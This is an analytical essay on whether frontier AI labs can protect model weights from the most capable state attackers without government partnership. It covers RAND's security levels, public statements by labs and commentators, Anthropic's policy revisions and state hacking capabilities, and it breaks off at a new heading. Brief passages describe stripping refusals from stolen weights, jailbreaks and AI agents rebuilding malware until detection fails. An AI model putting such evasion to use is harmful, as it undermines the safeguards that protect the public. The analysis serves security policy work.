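# Can frontier AI labs defend against the most capable state attackers without government partnership?

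## What does the claim say, and what does it take for granted?

The claim is that no company can protect its most advanced AI models from the most capable states without help from a government. AI developers, their former employees and writers on national security have made versions of this claim since 2023. Most of them have in mind frontier labs (companies that develop models at or near the most capable level of their time) in the United States. The worry is that a state could steal such a model through espionage, gaining it without the years of work and large sums of money that the lab needed to build it, and then use it in ways the lab would have blocked.

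### Why a copy is enough

An AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model performs well, and everything the model has learned is stored in them.

Producing a model's weights costs far more than using them. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the US research organization RAND that gave this debate much of its vocabulary, cited estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. Those prices are old now, but the gap between them makes theft attractive. A thief also needs computers to run the model and a description of its architecture, the arrangement of calculations that use the weights. RAND thought a thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

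Copying the weights leaves the original file in place, so the lab may not notice the theft. Nobody can recall the copy, and the lab can't control how it is used. A company that serves its model over the internet can watch what users ask, block dangerous requests and close accounts, but it can do none of this to someone running a stolen copy. Developers also train models to refuse certain requests, and a stolen copy keeps that training. But whoever holds the weights could remove those refusals and pass the altered model on, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, points out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says the risks of stolen weights are similar to those of weights that a developer publishes on purpose, except that the thief has no reputation, legal exposure or customers to worry about.

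### A scale for attackers and defences

The term "state hackers" covers everything from a routine phishing campaign to a years-long operation with agents on the ground. RAND separates these with a scale that sorts attacking operations into five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, each with a matching security level, SL1 to SL5.

| | The attacking operation | Budget, up to | Who typically runs it | A system at the matching security level |
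|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited expertise, for several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists | can likely thwart it |
| 2 | One broadly capable person, for several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | can likely thwart most such efforts |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, for several months; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | $1 million | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | can likely thwart it |
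| 4 | A hundred people from several professions, for a year, with state resources such as legal cover | $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | can likely thwart most standard operations |
| 5 | A thousand people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, for years, using access that a state built up over decades | $1 billion | The most capable states, for a handful of top priorities | could plausibly thwart most such operations |

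The rows describe operations, not countries. A leading state can run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. The same agency may therefore belong in row four for one target and row five for another, depending on how badly its government wants each target. The claim concerns row five, so "top state attacker" means a state running an OC5 operation.

The standard in the last column is also weaker for SL5 than for SL4. An SL4 system can "likely" thwart its attackers, but RAND asks only that an SL5 system could "plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" by the top institutions. A lab could therefore meet the SL5 standard and still lose its weights to one of the remaining operations. Labs are still some way from meeting even that standard. RAND judged SL5 impossible in 2024, and *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security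 Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) describes security reviews that now place both companies at or just below SL3.

The scale, including its round numbers of people and dollars, rests on expert judgement. RAND's team interviewed 32 people. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. Six worked on information security for governments, six were prominent in the security industry, four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier labs, and two specialized in insider threats, meaning harm by people with legitimate access.

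From these interviews and the literature, the team listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at the weights. These range from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, planted job applicants and military takeover. The team included a vector if they found a real case of it, if most experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that had never become public.

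The experts then scored how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), and debated the draft scores in workshops. Each defence went into the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 on the vector it protects against. Eight of the 38 vectors scored 1 for every class up to OC3 and above 1 for OC4 or OC5. A company has to add defences against those eight once it starts to worry about states.

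Most of the scores apply to an average technology company with SL1 security, so a 5 does not mean that the attack would work on a well-defended lab. An attack also counts as a success if it only brings the thief closer to the weights. Most experts commented on a minority of the vectors, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. RAND calls the result a rough average, a "center of mass" of opinion.

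That opinion was fairly solid about criminals and much less so about states. Experts disagreed about what it takes to reach SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The claim assumes that the truth lies somewhere in between. If the first group is right, the claim is false, because a well-run company can manage alone. If the second group is right, government help will not protect the weights either.

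Experts' views may depend on where they have worked. RAND's follow-up study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), asked 20 experts a partly new question and found a split over physical measures such as shielded rooms. Those from intelligence mostly thought them essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted they were necessary or worth the money. Outsiders cannot easily settle this from the public record, because many of the national-security experts in the 2024 study told RAND that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. That is a good reason to think known cases understate the danger, but it also means readers have to take part of the argument on trust.

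### Three forms of the claim

People who say that labs need government help may mean different things. The weak form of the claim is that such help is useful. A single case would establish this, such as a warning from an intelligence agency that let a lab fix a vulnerability it hadn't known about. A lab could accept the weak claim and still believe that it would withstand state attacks without help.

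The middle form of the claim is that a lab needs some things that only a government can provide. This is harder to show, because a lab without them must fall short of SL5 and no private substitute may do the job. Staff vetting is a good test case, because companies can do some of it themselves. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force that works with lab security staff and government specialists, sets out five tiers of private vetting. The upper tiers add interviews with the employee and with referees, and close monitoring of what the employee does on sensitive systems. The draft calls this scheme the "strongest feasible private-sector approximation" of government clearance, but lists as an open question whether it is good enough or whether government has to be involved.

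The strong form of the claim is that only a project the state runs or controls can be secure. Evidence that labs lack something doesn't establish this, since a government could supply what is missing and leave the lab in private hands. The evidence would have to show that a state project leaks less than a private lab with the same state help. Some weaknesses would be common to both, because a change of owner doesn't change the hardware. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on what it would take to secure a US national project, warns that building one from existing components would risk putting Chinese "trojan horses" into its data centres, and notes that most AI chip fabrication and packaging happens in Taiwan.

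The middle and strong forms also lead to different advice. A lab should seek a partnership with government if the middle form is true, but partnership is not enough if the strong form is true. A convincing case for the middle form therefore gives little support to the strong one, although people often shift from one to the other when they argue.

### What government help could consist of

The most limited kind of help a government can give is information. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who was lead author on RAND's 2024 report, proposes that US intelligence agencies regularly tell labs what they know about plans to steal, alter or sabotage AI systems. Much of that information is secret, so the government must first give some lab employees security clearances, which are permission to see classified information, granted after an investigation. Deciding whether to trust employees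 with the lab's own weights is a separate matter, for which Nevo wants federal agencies to develop a screening process, possibly with changes to employment law.

A government can also test a lab's defences by attacking them. Nevo suggests quarterly exercises led by the National Security Agency, US Cyber Command and the CIA. Their teams would use physical break-ins, insider credentials and zero-days, which are software flaws the vendor doesn't know about. On this view, commercial testers cannot imitate a state's methods closely enough.

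A cleared facility is a site that a government has approved for holding or discussing classified information. Thiergart and colleagues borrow the US intelligence community's construction rules for such sites but let the company's own security chief or site manager approve the result, so the site needs no government approval. Nevo would involve the government much more, through highly secure, government-owned data centres run as public-private partnerships, like the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

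A lab could accept all of this voluntarily, but binding rules would require it to. A separate RAND study looked at how the nuclear, chemical and health-care sectors enforce security standards, as possible models for AI. It found that a working regime needs an institution with the capacity to lead, stated requirements, a way to verify compliance and a means of enforcement. Binding rules could also help the labs. Nevo observes that a lab puts itself at a disadvantage if it spends heavily on security and its competitors do not. A rule that binds them all would reduce that disadvantage.

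The most extreme form of government involvement is nationalization, in which the state itself operates the lab or its main projects. Any lesser involvement counts as partnership as long as the lab remains privately owned and run, though running a private model in a government-owned data centre is close to nationalization.

### What the claim takes for granted

This matters only if a top state would use one of its few OC5 operations on a frontier lab. States are certainly interested. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the head of Strider, which sells intelligence on such threats, as saying that foreign spies target big technology firms "in the same way" as they target countries. That is evidence of targeting, but it does not show which row of the table the operations belong in.

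The better argument that a state would make theft a top priority is about future models. Thiergart and colleagues describe a lab close to automating AI research, whose model could speed up the development of its successors. A rival state would have strong reasons to steal or sabotage that model. But a state can also build its own models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose models matched leading US ones on several benchmarks with, by public accounts, about a tenth of the computing power. The closer a state's own labs are to the frontier, the less it gains from theft. If theft is only a standard priority, SL4 is the relevant level, and the claim about OC5 could be true without mattering much.

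The claim also usually assumes that the attacker is foreign and the lab's home government is friendly. RAND notes that organizations will find it significantly harder to secure their weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of domestic operations. A lab in such a country could give the attacker access by accepting government help.

The claim also assumes that weights are what matters. RAND chose to focus on weights partly because they are easier to guard than know-how, since the files are huge and few people need to read them in full. A training method can leak in a conversation or from a glimpse of a screen. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that stolen weights give a thief one working model at once, while a stolen method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, provided the thief has the computers and engineers to use it. By their figures, better methods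 halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Guarding know-how at the highest level could require cleared staff, travel restrictions and even living quarters on site. Including know-how strengthens the case for government help, since companies would struggle to impose such measures alone. It also means that defending the weights achieves less, because a rival may learn how to build the next model anyway.

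Finally, "defend" cannot mean making theft impossible. No security level guarantees that, and RAND's feasibility scores describe a single operation. If each of *n* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For example, a hypothetical defence that stops 95 per cent of attempts has about a 40 per cent chance of failing at least once in ten. Real attempts are not independent, since both sides learn from failures, but a defence can still be expected to hold only against some number of attacks over some period.

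How long that period has to be depends on the model. Weights lose much of their commercial and strategic value once rivals have something as good, so keeping them safe for a year or two may be enough. A model that could help a novice build a biological weapon stays dangerous after better models exist, so its developer would have to protect the weights for much longer.

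## Who has made the claim, and in what words?

AI developers, their former employees, and people with a background in national security have made the claim publicly since the summer of 2023. They want quite different things from government, and most ask for less than the claim's boldest wording suggests.

### What the developers have said

One of the earliest statements is *Frontier Model Security*, a July 2023 post by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic wanted governments to treat advanced AI as "something akin to 'critical infrastructure'", a category that includes financial services. Companies in such sectors share information about threats with government agencies and one another, and Anthropic thought the same arrangement would help labs "better guard against highly resourced malicious cyber actors".

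This is the weak form of the claim, that government help would make labs safer. Anthropic did not write that a lab must fail without it. Most of the post is about measures a company can take by itself, above all two-party control. Under that rule, nobody has standing access to critical systems, and anyone who needs access must give a colleague a reason and request it for a limited time. Anthropic thought even new labs without large resources could do this. It wanted governments to make such practices a condition of public contracts, and perhaps later to require them by law.

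The post contains no evidence about state attackers. Anthropic also stood to gain from its proposal. It was already adopting the practices it wanted governments to require, so a rule would have cost slower competitors more.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was blunter on the Dwarkesh Podcast the following month. He asked himself whether Anthropic could resist a state that made stealing its model weights a top priority, and answered, "No. They would succeed." Chief executives rarely talk like this about their own security, and one reason to believe the remark is that it could easily have worried customers and investors.

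Amodei's remark was also only about one small company in 2023. He thought Anthropic's security was very good compared with other companies of about 150 people. His standard was that stealing the model should cost more than training one, and Anthropic had not reached it yet. He did not say that a much larger and richer company would still lose, or that a government could have prevented the theft.

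Amodei inferred this from other thefts. Hackers had recently got into the email accounts of senior US officials through Microsoft, which provided the accounts, and he took this as a sign that if something is valuable enough, someone steals it. The example fits the claim awkwardly, since the victims were a government and one of the world's largest software companies. Later in the interview he predicted "substantial involvement of some kind of government", but he was answering a question about who should control very powerful models. Combining the two remarks would make him an early supporter of the middle form, but he did not combine them himself.

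By 2025 the requests had become more specific. On 6 March, Anthropic (2025) replied to an invitation from the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy to suggest ideas for an "AI Action Plan". In its summary of the reply, Anthropic recommended classified communication channels between labs and intelligence agencies, faster security clearances for people in the industry, and new security standards for AI infrastructure. Only a government can provide the channels and clearances, so Anthropic was now asking for things it could not buy. That moves Anthropic towards the middle form, though wanting these things does not mean it is unable to defend the weights without them. In the same document, Anthropic also called for tighter export controls on AI chips, which would slow its Chinese competitors.

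OpenAI (2025) sent its own reply a week later, asking the government to give companies "classified threat intelligence" to deal with risks such as economic espionage by China. This is again the weak form of the claim, and OpenAI offered no evidence of what would happen to its weights without that help.

OpenAI's request for help with security was part of a larger proposed bargain, in which AI companies would cooperate with the federal government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis" and get relief from state laws in return. OpenAI counted 781 AI bills that state legislators had introduced that year. The state rules it wanted overridden included those on "frontier model security", and it gave California's SB 1047 bill as the example.

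OpenAI also wanted faster facility clearances, which can take a year or longer to get. It wanted them so that it could build custom models for national-security agencies, not to get help guarding its weights. On exports, it wrote that controls on model weights, "if any", should balance the protection of American intellectual property against the spread of American models abroad. OpenAI would probably have put this more strongly if it had thought it was about to lose its weights to China.

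OpenAI sounds more self-reliant when it addresses other governments. In an account of its security for OpenAI for Countries, a programme for building AI infrastructure with foreign states, OpenAI promises that nobody will get access without its "direct approval" and says that monitoring and audits keep access tightly controlled. The two documents are consistent, because tight control of access may still fail against a top state attacker. But OpenAI had a reason to sound confident to prospective partners, which it did not have when asking Washington for intelligence.

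Google also replied to the White House, according to Just Security, but has been less prominent in this argument. Among developers, Anthropic has made most of the case.

### What former employees have said

Jeffrey Ladish made the middle form of the claim, and gave his reasons, in a February 2024 talk later published as *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. Ladish was one of two part-time members of Anthropic's security team until he left in 2022. By the time of the talk, he ran Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous uses of AI. His informed guess was that most labs were between SL2 and SL3. He expected top states to try hard to attack the leading labs, which would make SL5 necessary, and he said, "I think that we need government intervention to achieve Security Level 5."

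Much of Ladish's case is about incentives. Like Nevo, he thought heavy spending on security would put a lab at a disadvantage, and his rough guess was that SL5 might take a third of an AI company's budget. He thought existing incentives might get companies to SL3, and some perhaps to SL4, but no further. RAND had suggested that the necessary research could take as long as five years. Ladish said he didn't know whether that estimate was right and hoped somebody would prove it wrong.

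The remaining arguments are about things companies cannot do. Ladish agreed with Nevo that commercial testers are no substitute for a state's own attackers, and added that a private firm cannot legally use some of a state's methods, such as planting spies among the staff. Labs also need armed protection, because good network security is useless if somebody can walk out of the data centre with the drives. Hiring laws also limit how closely a company may screen applicants.

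If incentives are the whole problem, a law requiring every lab to spend the money would solve it, and the companies could do the work themselves. That would be government involvement, but a regulator with no secret information could provide it. Only the arguments about what companies cannot do support the middle form. Ladish did not separate those arguments from the one about incentives, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes to his conclusion.

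Ladish cited two past thefts by Chinese state attackers, who stole designs for the F-35 fighter through less secure contractors and took 22 million records from the database of US security-clearance applicants. These cases show what a determined state can get, but they give his claim limited support because the US government had strong reasons to protect both sets of secrets. He also expected that states had already stolen weights or other important secrets from AI companies, though he named no case.

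Ladish said that handing the whole problem to government would be "a recipe for disaster", because agencies have lost secrets too, move slowly, cannot pay the best engineers and know less about AI than the labs do. He wanted a partnership but admitted that he had no clear plan for one. Parts of his talk lean towards the strong form of the claim. He thought there was a strong argument for centralization, since several labs give an attacker several chances and some will always be less secure than others. He left open whether partnership might mean partial nationalization, but worried about a government having exclusive control of the technology.

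Ladish no longer had a lab's interests to protect, although his organization's work is to warn policymakers and the public about AI. He also told the audience that conversations with RAND's authors had influenced his thinking a lot, so his talk is more an elaboration of RAND's view than an independent opinion.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, devoted a chapter of his widely read essay series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) to the labs' security. He also forecast that the US government would eventually have its own AI project, so his argument is closer to the strong form than Ladish's. But that forecast is not evidence that only the state could keep the weights safe. Aschenbrenner also had a financial interest in the subject, because he had founded an investment firm focused on advanced AI.

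### What national-security writers have said

Arnold (2025), a political scientist, makes the claim in the most sweeping words. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, published in August 2025 on the defence and strategy website War on the Rocks, he wrote that asking companies to defend themselves against a determined state "is a recipe for failure". He wanted the government to sort AI models by risk, leave the least dangerous ones alone, and bring the most dangerous under rules like those for nuclear facilities. Under those rules, the government would audit the data centres, vet and clear the staff, and classify the models and the methods for building them as state secrets.

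That is a demanding version of the middle form, in which the labs would remain private but could not refuse the arrangement. Arnold did not go as far as the strong form, writing that a full "Manhattan Project-like program" might not be necessary.

He relied on *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, for evidence of the labs' weakness. It describes attacks costing less than $20,000 that could paralyse a data centre, and a way to reconstruct a small model's architecture from the power its hardware draws. He cited the FBI for evidence of the attackers' intentions, since its former director had spoken of opening a new China-related counterintelligence investigation every twelve hours. He also mentioned the indictment of a Chinese national for an alleged plot to steal AI technology from Google.

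This is reasonable evidence that labs are vulnerable and that China is interested. It does not show that companies would still be vulnerable if they tried much harder, which is what "a recipe for failure" implies. Arnold also complained that the FBI mostly catches spies after they have got in, which he thought was too late for technology this important. If so, the agencies would have to get better at prevention before a partnership with them was worth much.

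Arnold has no evident commercial stake. He has written at length about the harms of excessive government secrecy, so he was arguing against his usual inclination when he called for more secrecy. His most practical point is that secure data centres and protected supply chains take years to build, while labs release better models every few months, so a company or government that waits for proof of the danger will start too late.

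Two former White House officials made more modest statements in December 2026, after reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) relays their comments from a Financial Times report. Brianna Rosen, who served on the National Security Council and has studied both companies' security, argued the weak form of the claim, that labs would benefit from classified threat assessments and specialist expertise. Labs can get some of that expertise without a partnership, and Constantin reports that they have been hiring from US intelligence. The improvements Rosen said were needed are also ones that companies can make themselves: cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and restricting what employees can reach. The obstacle, she said, was that these measures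 could slow model development.

Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who had also led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency (NSA), told the newspaper that labs "could do a lot more" and "should frankly be required to". Mehta's article presents this as part of a push for government intervention. Neuberger does call for intervention, but in the form of a requirement, which makes sense only if companies can meet it, so her remark counts against the idea that labs have reached the limit of what they can do alone. It leaves open whether they would need help after doing a lot more.

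Both women know more than most outsiders about how states attack, and they may think more highly of government expertise than someone from the industry would. Neither said a lab needs that expertise to be safe.

On 8 December 2026 the NSA told the news site Axios that foreign intelligence services were targeting the labs' "models, research, and people", and that it was working with the labs to "collectively defend against that threat" (Lotz 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). It did not say what its help consisted of or whether that help had stopped any attack. The agency was also rebutting reports that it was slowing technological progress, which gave it a reason to present itself as a useful partner.

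### How Anthropic used the claim to change its policy

Most of these speakers use the claim to argue that somebody else should act. Anthropic has also used it to explain a change in its own commitments.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the current version of a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks that the company first published in September 2023. The original used if-then commitments. If a model crossed a capability threshold, such as being able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. It grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which do not correspond to RAND's security levels. Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left ASL-4 and above largely undefined.

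In a 2025 report on its ASL-3 protections, Anthropic described the commitment as a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that "will keep risks below acceptable levels". As written, the commitment would have required a company that could not protect such a model to stop training or deploying it.

Version 3.0 ended that arrangement on 24 February 2026. Anthropic divided its safeguards into those it plans to carry out regardless of what other companies do and more ambitious ones it recommends for the whole industry. In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had implemented ASL-3 alone and at reasonable cost, but that the stronger measures in the old policy "might prove outright impossible to implement without collective action". To illustrate the difficulty, it quoted RAND as saying that SL5 is "currently not possible" and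 "will likely require assistance from the national security community".

Anthropic gave two further reasons. First, it had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would be a clear signal that could persuade other companies and governments to act, but it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed one. In biology, for example, models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it could not prove from those results that the risk was high. Second, governments had moved slowly on AI safety, and in the United States the emphasis had shifted to competitiveness and growth.

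Version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, lists Anthropic's plans alongside its recommendations. The table shows the parts that matter most for protecting weights.

| What a model can do | Anthropic's own plan includes | Its recommendation to the industry on stolen weights |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Keep the ASL-3 protections or better | Take precautions against opportunistic theft |
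| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use | Roughly SL4, depending on who the likely attackers are |
| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, especially in AI | Fund "moonshot" security research; log all critical AI development and search the logs for threats | Roughly SL4 |

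Anthropic does not promise to reach SL4 itself. It writes of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The Frontier Safety Roadmap, a separate document, now sets out its detailed goals as public targets. Anthropic will grade itself on these targets but says they are not hard commitments.

### Does RAND's remark justify the change?

RAND's remark concerns SL5, and the highest level in Anthropic's recommendations is SL4. A company could agree with everything RAND wrote about SL5 and still commit to SL4. Attackers at SL4 have far smaller resources, so what is impossible at SL5 may well be achievable at SL4. Ladish thought SL5 was unachievable without government, but said some companies might reach SL4 under the incentives they already had.

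Anthropic did cite RAND when explaining why its old policy had become unworkable. That policy's undefined upper levels might well have required something like SL5, since the company had imagined withstanding misuse by states. But Anthropic's new recommendations set a lower bar. The SL5 remark cannot explain why the company won't commit to that lower bar, and in its post on version 3.0 it gave no separate argument that a company cannot reach SL4.

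Anthropic might answer that SL4 is hard enough, given its current ratings, but the main reason it gives in the policy is competition. If one developer stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its influence on safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

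"Collective action" in this sense means that every serious competitor accepts the same burden, which a government could require by law. Anthropic thinks that outside bodies with authority over all the relevant developers would be best, and suggests that auditors and standards organizations could do some of this in the meantime through voluntary schemes. RAND's "assistance from the national security community" refers instead to help that the companies lack. A lab may need someone to enforce common rules without needing an intelligence agency's help, so evidence for one need does not support the other. Anthropic's explanation conflates the two.

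For models at the highest threshold, Anthropic wants developers to show that stolen weights would not make catastrophe significantly more likely, even in the hands of people "backed by top-tier states". But the recommended security level, SL4, is not meant to stop a top state's highest-priority operations, and a model at this threshold might well attract them.

Anthropic tries to resolve this by matching the requirement to the strongest plausible attackers outside "a credible industry-wide safety regime". Members of the regime would not have to guard against theft by one another. If every leading AI power took part, SL4 might be enough against everyone else. But that would require something like an agreement between the United States and China, a far larger government contribution than clearances and briefings. Without one, SL4 looks too low, and RAND's remark about SL5 becomes relevant.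 To rely on that remark, Anthropic would have to concede that its recommendation might not stop the attackers it has in mind.

### Is the claim self-serving?

Critics charge that the claim excuses weaker commitments. On their account, Anthropic promised strong safeguards while they were still years away and kept the promise at the level it could reach. As the harder levels came closer, it turned them into recommendations for an industry it does not control. Nobody can blame a company for failing to do the impossible, so "impossible alone" is convenient for Anthropic to believe. The claim also shifts responsibility to governments that Anthropic itself describes as slow.

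A defense described as "impossible" may also be one that a lab has chosen not to adopt. A lab could keep its most capable weights on isolated servers if it were willing to stop selling access to the model, or to delay training for months while it built the facilities. Refusing to do so may be sensible, particularly if competitors would take the customers. But then the company has decided that the added security isn't worth the lost sales or the delay, and outsiders may reasonably ask how it reached that decision.

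An earlier amendment gives the critics some support. In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the security standard those safeguards had to meet. The standard already didn't require protection against highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state, and the amendment extended that exception to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

Anthropic argued that the weapons risk at that level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a trick for getting past a model's safeguards) than through theft of the weights. It also argued that the few employees who might be able to steal the weights did not change the risk much. That may be right, but the company removed the attackers who are hardest to stop from the standard's scope in the same month that the standard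 took effect.

In reply to the charge, Anthropic says it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 in ways that "made compliance easy to achieve", but thought this would betray the spirit of the policy. It chose instead "to acknowledge these challenges transparently" and to rewrite the policy before it reached those levels. This is a fair point, because the upper levels were still largely undefined, and a company that only wanted to appear committed could have set undemanding requirements for them and still called the policy a commitment.

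The dates also show that Anthropic did not invent the claim in 2026 to escape a promise. In August 2023, a month before the first version of the policy came out, Amodei said that a state would succeed. The company also says it recognized from the start that some later safeguards would be "difficult or impossible" to achieve alone, and hoped that governments would be ready to help by then. This implies, awkwardly for Anthropic, that it made the promise while doubting that it could keep it alone.

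Anthropic's new policy requires a Risk Report every three to six months that describes any gap between the company's protections and its recommendations for the industry. According to Mehta, Anthropic admitted in its August 2026 report that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against state-backed hackers using advanced techniques. In June 2026, the company also proposed a policy framework for large developers, itself included, which lists the theft of a covered model's weights as a "critical safety incident" (Anthropic, 2026).

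But the reply addresses a charge of concealment, while the critics mainly object to the loss of a constraint. Under the old policy, a company that could not secure a dangerous model had to stop, but now it may continue if it explains why the benefits justify the risk. If the explanation depends heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report. Arnold had already objected in 2025, when Amodei was proposing transparency laws, that disclosure does nothing to keep spies out.

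Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the automated-research threshold for AI, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It makes a similar promise for when all its relevant competitors can already make that argument and it cannot. Neither promise applies in a close race with rivals whose security is no better, although Anthropic says it would still strongly consider a pause.

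## Why might a company on its own lose to the most capable states?

Most people who claim that a top state would win say little about how. The fullest public explanation is in RAND's 2024 report, which Ladish and Anthropic both relied on. A top state can hold many zero-days at once, combine different kinds of attack, reuse expensive tools against many targets, and keep trying for years.

### What a top state brings to an attack

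RAND gathered some figures on the scale of state hacking, all now dated. US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. The US Department of Defense budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, plus $2.6 billion for training. North Korea allegedly spent between $400 million and $800 million, according to a 2015 news report.

These sums fit the idea that OC5 operations are rare. A billion-dollar operation spread over four years would have taken about 7 per cent of the 2020 American budget each year, so the Pentagon could have afforded several at once. The same operation would have taken at least 30 per cent of North Korea's.

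Estimates of how many hackers a state has are less reliable. RAND wrote that the FBI director had implied that China has more than 175,000 hackers. That number seems to come from his remark that Chinese hackers would outnumber the FBI's cyber staff by at least 50 to 1, even if the whole staff worked only on China. War on the Rocks' *From World Champions to State Assets* quotes the remark and adds that China relies on a fairly small pool of elite civilian hackers to find the most important flaws.

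Those flaws are most useful in large numbers. RAND contrasts an attacker who has two zero-days with one who has 50. Software monitoring and a few backup defences can stop the first, but RAND thinks the second can overcome them. Suppose a thief has to get past a firewall, a login system and a monitoring program. With two zero-days, the thief will probably get stuck, and the lab may notice the intrusion. With 50, the thief may well have one for each, including the monitoring program.

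Other attackers have zero-days too. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) at Google counted 90 that attackers used in 2025, after 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. They identified who used 42 of the 90. The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* reports that commercial spyware vendors definitely or probably used 18 of those, and state espionage groups used 15. The counts cover only detected attacks, so they are a poor guide to how many zero-days any state has in reserve.

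A state can also use the law to build up its reserve of exploitable flaws. China requires makers of network products to notify a ministry within a few days of reporting a flaw to the vendor, according to the Atlantic Council, a US think tank. RAND described the rule as giving the state notice before the vendor. Under either version, officials may hear of a flaw before a fix exists. Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* judges that these rules, together with government-backed competitions and private contractors, probably sustain one of the world's largest reserves of such flaws. The US government also keeps some flaws secret for its own use, but *Comparing the American and Chinese Zero-Day Pipelines* (Uren, 2025) relays a warning that the United States needs a stronger supply to remain competitive.

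A lab has to guard against every kind of attack at once. RAND lists 38 attack vectors in nine categories, including software flaws, stolen credentials, suppliers, physical access and human agents. Spending more on one category does not make up for a gap in another. An OC5 operation has specialists in all of them and can use one kind of attack to make another possible.

Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, is a well-known example of an attack by the most capable states. RAND cites reports that the attackers used at least four zero-day vulnerabilities, attacked five suppliers, and set up front companies to get a mechanic with a USB device into the plant at Natanz. The plant was a government facility, so state ownership doesn't guarantee safety.

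Few attack vectors are open only to states. Of the 38, the experts rated only the eight mentioned earlier as likely infeasible for attackers up to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. That count is rough, since a summary in RAND's report gives it as "about a dozen". For the other 30, the experts thought either that less capable attackers also had some chance of success or that no attacker had much chance.

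"Infeasible" and "feasible" are also loose terms here. A vector counted as infeasible if its success rate was 20 per cent or less, and as feasible if it was higher. Of the eight vectors, building hidden weaknesses into security products scored only 20 to 40 per cent even for OC5, while getting an agent hired scored over 80 per cent. Much of a top state's advantage therefore comes from doing familiar things better and combining them.

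States can also reuse what they build, which lowers the cost of each attack. RAND gives the example of a $500,000 flaw in the Chrome browser. An agency that uses such a flaw against 50 targets spends $10,000 on each, and adding another target costs very little. People often judge a system's security by the cost of breaking in from scratch, but a lab that would cost $500,000 to attack that way may be a cheap target for a state.

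Reusing a flaw is risky for the attacker because each victim may discover and report it, and the vendor can then fix it for everyone. Agencies therefore have a reason to save their best tools for important targets, and in an OC5 operation the lab is one of them.

Repeated attacks take less effort now than when RAND collected its scores, because of AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group that targeted more than 20 organizations. The group's AI agents tested its malware against security products and, if it was detected, rebuilt it until it no longer was. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* reports the first time the company found an attacker using a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped develop.

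These tools help weaker attackers as well. Anthropic thinks AI has "collapsed" the gap in labour and tools between state operations and individual hackers. If so, some attack vectors that RAND thought only states could use may now be open to criminals, and labs need stronger defences whether or not a state is targeting them. But AI does not give a lone hacker recruited agents or access that a state has built up over decades.

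In a 2025 proposal for IFP, a US think tank, Nevo expected attackers to benefit from AI sooner than defenders, because defenders often have to evaluate, approve and coordinate a change before they can make it.

### How persistence changes the odds

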